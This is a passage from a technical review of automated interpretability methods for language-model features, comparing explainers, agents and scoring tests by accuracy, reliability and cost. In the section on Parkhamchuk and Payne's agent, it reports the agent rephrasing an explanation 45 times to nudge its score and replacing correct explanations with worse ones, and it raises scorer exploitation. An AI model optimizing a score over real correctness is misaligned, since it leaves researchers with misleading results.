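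The experiment's weakness is that the same model wrote and tested each explanation, so changing the model changed both the explainer and the judge. GPT-4o may have written better explanations and then judged them more strictly, which would explain the drop in fuzzing scores.

Earlier tests did find an advantage for stronger explainers. OpenAI reported in 2023 that scores rose with the explainer's capabilities, and EleutherAI found in 2024 that open-weight models did somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paulo and colleagues saw no gain from having the models of that period reason step by step, and *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that it lowered simulation scores.

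Newer models seem to make a larger difference. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from Neuronpedia by generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from an explanation that activate the feature to at least half its known maximum. Over six layers in three subject models, accuracy averaged 27% for GPT-4o mini, 41% for GPT-5 and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of that gap may come from the prompts. Neuronpedia's default explanations follow OpenAI's original method, whose token-list prompt also did poorly in Boggust and colleagues' test.

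#### A formal language for explanations

Boggust and colleagues mainly aimed to replace free-text explanations with a small formal language. Its units are the symbol (an exact string), the lexeme (a word in any of its forms) and the field (anything in a category of meaning). An explanation can chain these units or restrict them to a context. A feature that responds to times followed by "p.m." is written as `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

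The format makes explanations shorter and more consistent. The median length was 41 characters, versus 139 for the marked-text prompt. Given different samples of the same feature's examples, the explainer produced identical structured descriptions 33.6% of the time, while the free-text descriptions from the marked-text prompt never matched exactly. Consistency helps a program find duplicates. Two Gemma features that fire on "Advertisement" both received the description `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, but their free-text descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers".

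The structured format scored lower than the marked-text prompt by 0.05 to 0.07 in detection, 0.05 to 0.09 in fuzzing and 0.12 to 0.19 in purity, and about the same in clarity. Boggust and colleagues describe it as equally accurate, which overstates its performance. Part of the loss may have occurred because the scorer had to learn the language from a brief description, and part because the explainer was given 10 examples instead of 20.

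People had less trouble with structured explanations. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate a feature and one near miss that wouldn't. On 9 of 12 features, the experts separated the activating phrases from the near miss at least as well with structured explanations as with unstructured ones. The format is a good choice for grouping or searching a large set of labels, but a poor one if the goal is high detection scores.

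### Sampling many explanations and keeping the best

A single call returns whatever explanation the model happens to produce. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, generated many and kept the one that best predicted the activations. They worked on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, but the method would also work for dictionary features:

1. GPT-4o mini writes 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, from varying sets of 10 to 20 strong excerpts.
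2. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B, trained to simulate activations, scores every description on 25 other excerpts.
3. The team fine-tunes GPT-4o mini on the winning descriptions.
4. The fine-tuned model writes 25 descriptions for every neuron in the subject model, and the simulator picks the best.

Neurons can have strong negative activations as well as positive ones, so each neuron got two descriptions, one for each sign. Labelling all 458,752 neurons cost $15,951 for writing descriptions and $5,174 for testing them by simulation, or 4.6 cents per neuron. This covered 50 candidate descriptions per neuron, at about 0.09 cents each. Testing took only a quarter of the money because the simulator was a small model built for that task.

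On 100 neurons, the selected descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61. A human expert, who could also use the simulator to revise descriptions, averaged 0.55 and took 3.6 minutes per neuron. The gains from sampling more candidates shrank quickly, but 50 candidates from the fine-tuned model gave as good a result as 150 from the original.

Choi and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the descriptions from the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, and it did slightly better still. Both trained explainers need fewer attempts, but they still need the evidence, because they read excerpts as the original did.

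### Explainers that read the feature's direction

A different kind of trained explainer needs no excerpts when it runs, because it reads the feature's direction in the dictionary instead.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained such explainers on labels that already existed. They inserted the direction into a prompt in place of a word, as if asking what that word means, and trained the explainer to answer with the feature's Neuronpedia label. The training minimizes

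$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(E \mid v, \ell)\bigr]$$

where *v* is the direction, ℓ is the layer and *E* is the label. The explainer thus gets credit for reproducing a label whether or not the label is right.

The table gives simulation scores for held-out features of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Source of the explanation | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Trained copy of the subject model | 0.45 |
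| Trained Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its activations with the subject's | 0.45 |
| Trained Llama 3.1 70B, without that step | 0.40 |
| Trained Qwen3 8B | 0.41 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 0.43 |
| Untrained copy of the subject model, best of five tries | 0.36 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.34 |

A copy of the subject model has an advantage because it already uses the same directions in its own processing. The larger Llama matched it only after Li and colleagues trained a mapping between the two models' activations.

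The trained explainer scored slightly higher than the labels it learned from, probably because errors in individual labels partly cancel out over many examples. For example, one feature fires on phrases such as "rather than". Its Neuronpedia label mentions technical terms about algorithms, but the trained explainer described phrases that indicate comparison or contrast.

Li and colleagues stress that 1,024 features per layer are enough to reach 80% of the final simulation score, but 80% of 0.45 is only 0.36, which the untrained model reached with the best of five tries. The small training set did improve similarity to Neuronpedia's labels, to about 54 on a scale of 100, compared with 40 for the untrained model. Training on the full set took about four million labels, nearly the whole collection of dictionaries, which leaves few features for the explainer to label.

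#### Training on activations instead of labels

He and colleagues begin with the same kind of imitation and then use the subject model to correct the explainer. For each feature, the explainer writes six candidate explanations, and another language model writes four texts from each one. A candidate's score is the strongest activation that any of its texts produces:

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T(e)} a(t)$$

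Here *T*(*e*) is the set of texts written from explanation *e*, and *a*(*t*) is the feature's highest activation on text *t*. Training then makes the explainer more likely to produce the best candidate and less likely to produce a weaker one. The weaker one is usually the highest-scoring candidate among those at least 15% below the best, so the explainer learns from plausible mistakes. He and colleagues ran two rounds, with new candidates in the second.

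The table gives averages of three measures reported for six layers in three models. The input score is the share of explanations whose matching texts activate the feature more than neutral texts do. The output score is how often a judge can use the explanation to identify which of three sets of texts was produced by steering with the feature.

| Explainer | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
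|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% |

An explainer with 8 to 27 billion parameters beat two much stronger general models, although its starting labels came from GPT-4o mini. But the generative measure favours this explainer because the measure closely resembles its training reward. Both give high scores to an explanation that names one reliable trigger, even if the feature also fires on much else. He and colleagues found signs of this trade-off when they generated more candidates per feature, which raised generative accuracy but lowered the output score. They did not use detection or fuzzing, which would penalize explanations that are too narrow.

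### How many features repay the training

Training pays for itself once a team has explained more than

$$N^* = \frac{F + L\,e_0}{e - t}$$

features. Here *F* is the fixed cost of training, *L* is the number of starting labels, *e*<sub>0</sub> is the price of each label, *e* is the cost of the explanation that the trained model replaces, and *t* is the cost of running the trained model.

For a subject model with 8 or 9 billion parameters, He and colleagues' procedure takes 9 to 11 hours on one Nvidia A100, or about $20 at an assumed $2 an hour. It also needs about 60,000 calls to a text generator, which would cost about $17 at GPT-5 mini's prices, assuming 200 input tokens and 120 output tokens per call. Buying 10,000 starting labels from GPT-4o mini would add $2. Once trained, the explainer costs roughly 0.001 cents per feature to run.

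| Explanation it replaces | Cost per feature | Features needed to recover $40 | Features needed to recover $1,040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 40 excerpts | 0.98 cents | about 4,100 | about 106,000 |
| GPT-4o, 20 excerpts | 0.28 cents | about 14,000 | about 370,000 |
| GPT-4o mini, 20 excerpts | 0.017 cents | about 250,000 | about 6.5 million |

The last column adds $1,000 for an engineer's time, which is more realistic for a team that hasn't done this before. He and colleagues also trained a separate explainer for each layer, and the dictionaries they used have at most 131,072 features per layer. At that size, training an explainer costs more than using a cheap model. Training makes more sense for a team that wants better explanations than a cheap model gives.

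Training an explainer can also use up most of a small dictionary. For Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues trained on 15,000 of the dictionary's 16,384 features and tested the explainer only on features it hadn't seen. A team with a shortlist can train on the features outside it if the dictionary has enough of them.

Transluce's fine-tuning pays off much sooner because it replaces a more expensive procedure. Judging by its bill, writing and scoring a candidate cost about 0.057 cents with the original GPT-4o mini and 0.092 cents with the fine-tuned version, which cost twice as much per token. Fifty candidates from the fine-tuned model therefore cost 4.6 cents, compared with 8.6 cents for the 150 that the original model needed to reach the same quality. Producing the training descriptions cost about $115, so at a saving of 4 cents per description, the method breaks even after roughly 2,900 descriptions,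 not counting the fee for fine-tuning.

None of this reduces the cost of testing. A direction-reading explainer still needs a pass over the corpus if the team wants to test its explanations on real excerpts. It is most useful for features that activate too rarely to provide evidence, and for directions that aren't in any dictionary.

### Agents that form and test hypotheses

An agent can notice that an explanation is wrong and try another. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built one from GPT-5, which plays several roles in a loop:

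1. It reads the ten strongest excerpts and proposes several hypotheses about the feature.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature.
3. A program runs the sentence through the subject model and returns the activation.
4. The agent accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different sentence.
5. When every hypothesis is settled or the turns run out, the agent combines the accepted ones into a final explanation.

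An agent can test an explanation on new inputs, which an explainer that only reads excerpts can't do. Neuronpedia's explanation for one Qwen3 4B feature was negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to the ending of "can't".

Han and colleagues compared the agent with single-call explanations, also by GPT-5, on ten features in each of 12 layers. With the agent, average generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while predictive accuracy, a simulation score, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. As with SAEExplainer, the larger gain is on the measure closest to the method's own procedure, since the agent uses its turns to write sentences and check whether they activate the feature.

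Starting with more hypotheses raised predictive accuracy slightly, from 0.648 with five to 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. Han and colleagues say that five hypotheses used the fewest tokens, but they report 26,500 per turn for both five and ten. The 31,500 they report for fifteen is 19% more than 26,500, which matches their comparison of fifteen with ten, so the figure for five is probably the mistake. They also give the default number of hypotheses as four in one place and ten in another.

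At GPT-5.2's prices, a turn of 26,500 tokens would cost about 8 cents if a tenth of the tokens are output. Ten such turns would cost about 80 cents, roughly 80 times the cost of the single explanation that the same model writes in Chen and colleagues' pipeline.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* describes another agent that tests competing hypotheses, in this case with controlled prompts. The paper reports that the agent produces better explanations than a single call, both for Gemma 2 models and for transformers trained with most of their weights at zero.

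### An agent that didn't beat the standard pipeline

In the forum post *automating interpretability with agents* (2026), Parkhamchuk and Payne reported a less favourable result. Their agent, which cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, could look up excerpts from the whole activation range, write test sentences, steer the model and score its own drafts. They compared it with EleutherAI's delphi library and human interpretability researchers on 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated explanations and did the scoring.

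| Source | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's headline comparison is 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for delphi, but 58% is the experts' detection score, while the other two are averages. The experts' average is 67.6%, so they still came last, though by a smaller margin.

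Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores have an upper limit and that the features may determine it. If a feature mixes several meanings, no short explanation can predict it well. As evidence, which they call weak, they report that scores depended on how much of a feature's activation came from its most common token. The best explanation averaged 92% for the five features with the most activation concentrated on that token and 77% for the five with the least, and switching methods didn't close the gap.

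A ceiling could explain why the agent and delphi tied, but not why the experts scored so far below both. The experts tried to be complete and precise, which seems to have lowered their scores because the scorer had trouble applying their qualifications. For a feature that fires on "so far", delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% in detection. The expert's explanation also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%.

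Transluce's experiment supports this reading. Its human expert could see the simulator's score and revise explanations to raise it, and finished only 0.06 behind the automated method.

On one feature, the agent tested four theories and then rephrased its answer 45 times to raise its score by 2%. In several runs it found a correct explanation partway through and replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and delphi, so better explanations than theirs were possible, unless the script gained only by exploiting flaws in the scorer.

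The conflict with SAGE is smaller than it looks, because SAGE's big gain was in generative accuracy, which Parkhamchuk and Payne didn't measure. Its gain in predicting activations was modest, and it used a much stronger model. Agents seem to be good at finding sentences that do or don't activate a feature, but nobody has shown a large improvement in detection or fuzzing. The studies covered only 27 and 120 features, so a moderate difference in either direction is still possible.

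### Escalating only the failures

Most features don't need an agent. A pipeline can explain the whole shortlist with single calls, test the results, and use the expensive method only where the first explanation fails. If the first method costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per feature and the second *c*<sub>2</sub>, both including tests, and a share *p* of features fail, the total for *N* features is

$$C = N\,(c_1 + p\,c_2)$$

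Escalation costs less than using the second method on every feature if *p* is below 1 − *c*<sub>1</sub>/*c*<sub>2</sub>. Chen and colleagues' pipeline costs 2.35 cents, so with an agent at 50 cents, escalation is cheaper unless more than 95% of features fail.

Two cheap steps are worth adding in between. The first is to repeat the test on new excerpts, because detection scores vary between draws and some failures are due to chance. The second is to make another single call with different evidence. In the example below, the shortlist has 4,400 features and a quarter fail the first test. The numbers of features that reach the later steps are assumptions.

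| Step | Features | Cost per feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call and a test | 4,400 | 2.35 cents | $103 |
| Fresh test of the failures | 1,100 | 1.37 cents | $15 |
| Second call with new evidence, and a test | 800 | 2.35 cents | $19 |
| Agent, and a test | 500 | 51.4 cents | $257 |
| All steps | | | $394 |

Using the agent on every feature would cost $2,260. Using it only on the 500 failed features still takes 65% of the money for 11% of the features, so its success rate matters. If it rescues 200 of the 500, each rescue costs $1.28, and if it rescues 50, each costs $5.14. A pilot on 50 failed features would cost about $26 and give a rough estimate of the success rate.

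The pilot needs a control because features chosen for their low scores will tend to score higher the next time even if nothing has improved. The team should test the old and new explanations on the same fresh excerpts. It should also average the two scores from a retest instead of keeping the better one.

Whether an agent is likely to help can depend on why an explanation failed. Parkhamchuk and Payne read delphi's explanations of 50 features and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, a kind of mistake that test sentences can expose. Another seven described the input when the feature was about the output. Their agent had the tools to detect this but rarely used them, since doing so didn't raise the score. Listing the tokens that the feature promotes costs almost nothing and would be a better first step than running an agent.

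Escalating features by score also misses explanations that score well but are wrong. One of the output features predicts words related to applications. Delphi's explanation covered only the feature's input patterns and scored 85.5% in detection, while the explanation from the expert who identified its effect scored 55%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind, so a team should check promoted tokens for every shortlisted feature, including those that passed.

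## How much to spend on scoring explanations

Detection and fuzzing scores agree with human judgments about as well as simulation scores do, and even the cheaper form of simulation costs more than five times as much. The money saved can pay for the longer and repeated tests a team needs to rank individual features. When van der Ben and colleagues repeated a short test on new excerpts, the ten features with the highest detection scores were almost entirely different.

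### Price and agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 explanations on a total of 700 excerpts. A rating of 1 meant the explanation was unrelated to the text, and a 4 meant it described the tokens on which the feature was active. They then used rank correlation to measure how closely each automated score's ordering of the explanations matched the human ordering, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

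The costs are for 100 excerpts per feature at 2024 prices. Llama 3.1 70B does the scoring, except for the embedding score, which uses a much smaller model. The paper gives a single correlation for simulation, so both rows show the same value.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | none | $50 | 0.32 |
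| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | 0.60 |

The cheaper form of simulation requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens in its prompt. Companies selling access to the best closed models didn't provide these probabilities, so a team using one of those models had to simulate token by token. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that would have cost $219,100.

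Prices have fallen since, but simulation is no cheaper relative to fuzzing. At OpenAI's November 2026 prices for GPT-6 Luna, the same token counts would cost about $210 for fuzzing and $7,300 for token-by-token simulation.

With only 81 explanations, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and from about 0.43 to 0.72 for detection, so the order of the top three scores is uncertain. The rating scale may also favour fuzzing, because its highest rating is about tokens. The scale doesn't cover whether the explanation rules out text on which the feature doesn't activate. The embedding score's low correlation is harder to attribute to chance.

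Simulation may pick up differences in explanation quality that the easier tests, fuzzing and detection, miss. On 100 features, explanations written by people and by Llama 70B had almost the same median scores in fuzzing (0.75 and 0.76) and detection (0.74 for both), but in simulation people scored 0.36 and Llama 0.29. Using token-by-token simulation to compare two explainers on 300 features would cost about $110 at the 2024 price, which is affordable for a one-off decision.

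### Why two scores are better than one

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores on 800 explanations. Fuzzing and simulation, which both test whether an explanation picks out the right tokens, have a rank correlation of 0.75. Detection and the embedding score, which both test whether it picks out the right texts, have a correlation of 0.71. Correlations between the two groups are often weaker, such as 0.44 between detection and simulation and 0.28 between embedding and simulation.

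One feature fires on words such as "is" in "This is needed because". The explainer described it as firing on verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The description scored 0.90 in fuzzing, because the marked words were linking verbs. It scored 0.43 in detection, worse than guessing, because linking verbs also appear in a lot of text where the feature does not fire.

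Another explanation, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, had an embedding score of 0.74 and a simulation score of 0.04. The active texts mentioned movement, but the scorer predicted activity on "waited" instead of "to close down", where the feature fired.

Running detection and fuzzing together covers both kinds of error for $1,264 per 100,000 features, about a third of the cost of the cheaper simulation. The embedding score costs less than a tenth as much as detection, and Paulo and colleagues suggest using it to separate bad explanations from good ones before refining them. That is reasonable if a low score only triggers a second attempt, but the score is too crude to justify discarding a feature. For example, the explanation about conjunctions that correctly picked out "plus" had a simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score of 0.43.

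### Choosing the scorer

A weaker scorer gives lower scores to the same explanations. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 70B with Llama 8B, the median score fell from 0.76 to 0.70 in fuzzing and from 0.74 to 0.70 in detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about nine times as much as Llama 70B but did no better on either test.

Puri and colleagues compared scorers on the related task of rating whether a text expresses the concept in a feature's description. They used GPT-4o's ratings of about 288,000 texts as the standard. The table shows how often five cheaper models gave the same rating.

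| Scorer | Clearly expressed | Partly expressed | Not expressed | "Valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 45% | 93% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compressed | 93% | 32% | 89% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 15% | 82% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70% | 10% | 77% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% | 22% | 64% | 9% |

The last column is probably the share of answers in a usable format. The paper defines it as the share of texts that the model classified correctly, but a model that matched GPT-4o on 64% of the most common class couldn't be correct only 9% of the time overall.

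Llama 70B and GPT-4o mini look about equally good, but they make different mistakes. GPT-4o mini misses more of the clear matches, while Llama 70B finds matches in texts that GPT-4o rated as non-matches. Llama's kind of mistake can do more damage because most texts don't express the concept. Llama disagreed with GPT-4o on just over 11% of the non-matches, or about 27,500 texts, which is more than the 19,716 that GPT-4o rated as clear matches. The harm depends on how many of those 27,500 texts Llama rated as partial matches, since the method discards partial matches.

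Puri and colleagues conclude that models smaller than Llama 8B are probably not good enough. However, they judged models by their agreement with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini may agree with it partly because the same company trained both. All the models are also from 2024. A team considering a cheap current model can repeat the comparison on a few thousand texts, preferably with some human ratings.

### Sampling error with 20, 100 and 200 excerpts

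A detection score is an estimate from a limited number of excerpts. If half of the *m* excerpts are active and the scorer is right with probability *p* on both kinds, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

The table assumes that *p* is 0.75, close to the typical score in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, and uses their 2024 prices.

| Excerpts | Standard error | 95% margin | Cost of detection per feature |
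|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.097 | ±0.19 | 0.12 cents |
| 100 | 0.043 | ±0.08 | 0.59 cents |
| 200 | 0.031 | ±0.06 | 1.18 cents |

With 20 excerpts, a feature whose true score is 0.75 can easily score 0.60 or 0.90. Twenty excerpts are therefore enough to find explanations that fail completely, but not to rank the rest. Even 200 excerpts can't reliably separate a feature at 0.75 from one at 0.80. Each feature would need about 600 excerpts for that difference to be two standard errors.

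The formula assumes that excerpts are independent, but several excerpts from one document provide less information than the same number from different documents. It also accounts only for random variation in which test excerpts are drawn, and other choices in the pipeline can change a score.

### Rerunning the pipeline with one choice changed

Van der Ben and colleagues changed four of these choices one at a time. They used four text collections (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code), five draws of excerpts, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini) and three rewordings of each explanation. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

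Reliability here is the intraclass correlation introduced earlier, and the paper rates anything below 0.5 as poor. For detection, reliability with new draws was only 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. The table shows the effect of changing the corpus or the explainer.

| Score | New corpus, Pythia | New corpus, Apertus | New explainer, Pythia | New explainer, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
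| Fuzzing | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Simulation | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Purity | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Detection holds up well when the explainer changes, but no score holds up when the text does.

#### Pipeline choices against dictionary design

Many papers use these scores to argue that one sparse autoencoder design is more interpretable than another. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared three designs and estimated how much each choice contributes to the variation in scores. Each cell gives the percentage for Pythia, then for Apertus.

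| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Dictionary design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

These percentages come from the paper's appendix, and a few of the figures in its main text differ by several points. They exclude differences between features and add up to about 100, so they only show how the five sources compare.

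The paper's main result is that the four pipeline choices together outweigh the design. This comparison is lenient because it sets the sum of four sources against one, but in every row the largest pipeline choice alone also outweighs the design.

On Apertus, however, design affects detection more than the explainer or the wording does. In the paper's results, one design averages 0.70 on detection and the other two each average 0.62, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The paper describes all the differences between designs on Apertus as small, but this one is closer to large than to small.

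Scores from two papers that used different corpora are therefore weak evidence of which dictionary is better. Comparing two dictionaries requires the same corpus, excerpts, explainer and scorer for both, and preferably several draws.

#### What a new draw changes

According to the appendix, a new draw consists of 10 excerpts chosen at random from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly. The explainer then writes a new explanation, which gets its own scores. The detection test uses only 20 excerpts, half of which activate the feature.

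Most of the instability probably comes from the test excerpts. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variables, but the simulation scores ranged from -0.18 to 0.73. A team can't detect this problem by checking whether repeated explanations agree.

Rankings by simulation and purity were about as unstable as rankings by detection. Only rankings by fuzzing kept noticeably more of the same top features from one draw to the next. The next table converts the published overlap figures into the average number of features that two draws share, out of 239 for Pythia and 159 for Apertus.

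| Score | Top 10, Pythia | Top 10, Apertus | Top 20, Pythia | Top 20, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Fuzzing | 2.3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Simulation | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Purity | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend a stability check before anyone interprets such scores. A pipeline passes if its reliability is at least 0.5 and the overlap of the top features is at least twice what chance would give. The second threshold is too low to be much use, because for the top 10 of 239 features, twice the chance level is less than one shared feature.

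#### Would a longer test do better?

It probably would, because the features in this experiment had similar scores. On Pythia, the detection scores in each draw had a standard deviation of only about 0.055. Each score comes from yes-or-no answers on ten active and ten inactive excerpts, so it moves in steps of 0.05. Many features must therefore tie, which makes the choice of a top ten partly arbitrary.

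The scores in Paulo and colleagues' main experiment are far more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. With that much variation between features, chance differences in the test excerpts alone would limit reliability to about 0.73 for a 20-excerpt test and about 0.96 for a 200-excerpt test. Actual reliability would be lower because the evidence examples vary too.

The other scores are also in doubt. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, while randomly assigned explanations get a median of 0.51 in Paulo and colleagues' version, so the test barely separated real explanations from random ones. The paper describes simulation as predicting a value for every token, but the prompt in its appendix calls for one number per text. If the appendix is accurate, the simulation results apply to a much coarser test than the one in the cost table.

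The experiment is good evidence that short tests on small corpora can't rank features, but its reliability figures shouldn't be applied to other pipelines. A team can measure the reliability of its own pipeline by scoring 250 features on five draws each, which costs about $30 at Chen and colleagues' 2.35 cents per feature.

### What an unreliable score does to a shortlist

Suppose a team keeps the features with the highest scores. If a share *ρ* of the variation in scores reflects true quality, the expected quality of the features it keeps is

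$$G = i\sqrt{\rho}$$

standard deviations above average. The factor *i* depends on how selective the team is, and for the top 10% it is about 1.76. With a perfect score, the team would gain the full 1.76. With detection's reliability of 0.178, it gains only 0.74.

Averaging over repeated draws helps. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* draws:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

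| Draws averaged | Reliability | Gain in true quality | Share of the true top 10% that makes the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 1.20 | 45% |
| 14 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 64% |
| Perfect score | 1.00 | 1.76 | 100% |

Reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes 14 draws at the Pythia figure and 40 at the Apertus figure. The first few draws bring most of the benefit.

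These numbers assume that true quality and errors both follow bell curves, that errors have the same spread for every feature, and that errors are independent across draws. The steps of 0.05 partly violate the first assumption. "True quality" here means a feature's average score over endless draws, which may not match what a person would call a good explanation.

Fourteen draws of 20 test excerpts total only 280 excerpts. If most of the error comes from the choice of excerpts, a single detection test with 280 excerpts would do nearly as well as 14 separate tests, for about 1.6 cents.

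Drawing more samples can't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Puri and colleagues took the top 10% of Choi and colleagues' neuron descriptions by simulation score. These had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, and their purity was worse, so a high simulation score didn't mean that the neuron responded only to the concept in its description.

### Steady averages

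An unreliable score can still have a stable average, because independent errors cancel out. On Pythia, a new draw moved a typical feature's detection score by about 0.05, so the average over 239 features should move by about 0.05/√239, or 0.003. The actual averages stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, although the ranking of the features was close to random.

Averaging over features doesn't cancel errors that all features share. The average simulation score on Pythia went from -0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, and average purity went from 0.30 to 0.62. For both scores, the five draws rank in the same order on Apertus as on Pythia. Something about each draw seems to have shifted all the scores together, perhaps a random seed that picked the same positions in every feature's list of excerpts.

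### When a low score isn't noise

A feature that scores well on one corpus and badly on another may be specialized. One Pythia feature that responds to product descriptions has a simulation score of 0.81 on the Pile but 0.44 on Wikipedia, where the explainer described disclosures and directives instead. Another gets explanations about bacteria on the Pile and computer viruses on code, but its simulation score is at least 0.69 on all four corpora.

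Repeated draws within each corpus can show whether a difference in a feature's scores between corpora is real or noise. If the feature scores high on every draw from the Pile and low on every draw from Wikipedia, the difference is real and the label should mention the kind of text. If its scores vary as much within the Pile as between the two corpora, the difference is probably noise. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that reliability was poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, so features specializing in one kind of text can't explain all of the unreliability.

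A low score can also mean that the feature is easier to describe by its effects. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better than others on intervention scoring. That test generates up to eight tokens from each of 30 prompts, with and without extra activation of the feature, and calculates

$$S = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(z \mid \text{changed text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\bigr]$$

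where *p*(*z* | text) is the probability that the scorer assigns to the explanation *z* after reading the text. The score is high if the explanation becomes more likely when the feature is stronger. All features need an equally strong push, because a strong enough one makes the model produce the same words every time, which is trivially easy to describe.

### A cut-off in practice

*DECODE* describes a tool that uses scores to select what people should look at. Its test case has 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each feature gets explanations from three explainers, and each explanation gets detection, fuzzing and embedding scores.

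By default, a feature whose nine scores average below 0.35 goes straight into the "Need Revision" category. Features above the cut-off go to people who judge whether the explanations fit. Those marked for revision are kept for another review, where people decide whether the explainers missed a pattern or the feature has none.

Guessing gives 0.5 on all three scores, so hardly any feature should average below the 0.35 cut-off. Yet the paper reports that the cut-off divides the features roughly in half. It probably applies to rescaled scores, so a team shouldn't copy it.

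Relying on scores alone worked badly. A version without people used the cut-offs as final labels and marked 58% of the features with no coherent pattern as well explained. It correctly identified only 10% of them, while the three experts identified 67% to 87%. These rates come from 233 features, many of which the tool had picked because they were hard to classify, so the failure rate over a whole dictionary could be much lower. One of the paper's authors set the correct answers with help from Claude Opus 4.8.

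Each expert labelled 138 to 168 items in about two hours, and a classifier trained on those labels labelled the rest. The experts' labels were far more accurate, scoring 0.60 to 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. At the experts' pay of $70 an hour, a label cost about $0.80 to $1.10, at least 60 times as much as detection and fuzzing on 100 excerpts each. It is therefore better to have experts label the features that matter most to a study than to have them train a classifier to label all the others.

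### A spending order

A team can start by scoring every explanation with a cheap method, then run better tests only where the results could change a decision. The example uses a shortlist of 4,400 features and the 2024 scoring prices. The feature counts for the later steps are assumptions.

| Step | Features | Test | Cost per feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 4,400 | Detection, 40 excerpts | 0.24 cents | $10 |
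| Second draw near the threshold | 1,100 | Detection and fuzzing, 100 new excerpts each | 1.26 cents | $14 |
| Full scoring | 50 | Detection and fuzzing, 200 excerpts each, on five draws | 12.6 cents | $6 |
| Human check | 50 | One expert label | about $1 | $50 |

The total is about $80. Token-by-token simulation of all 4,400 features would cost $823 and give each feature only one score.

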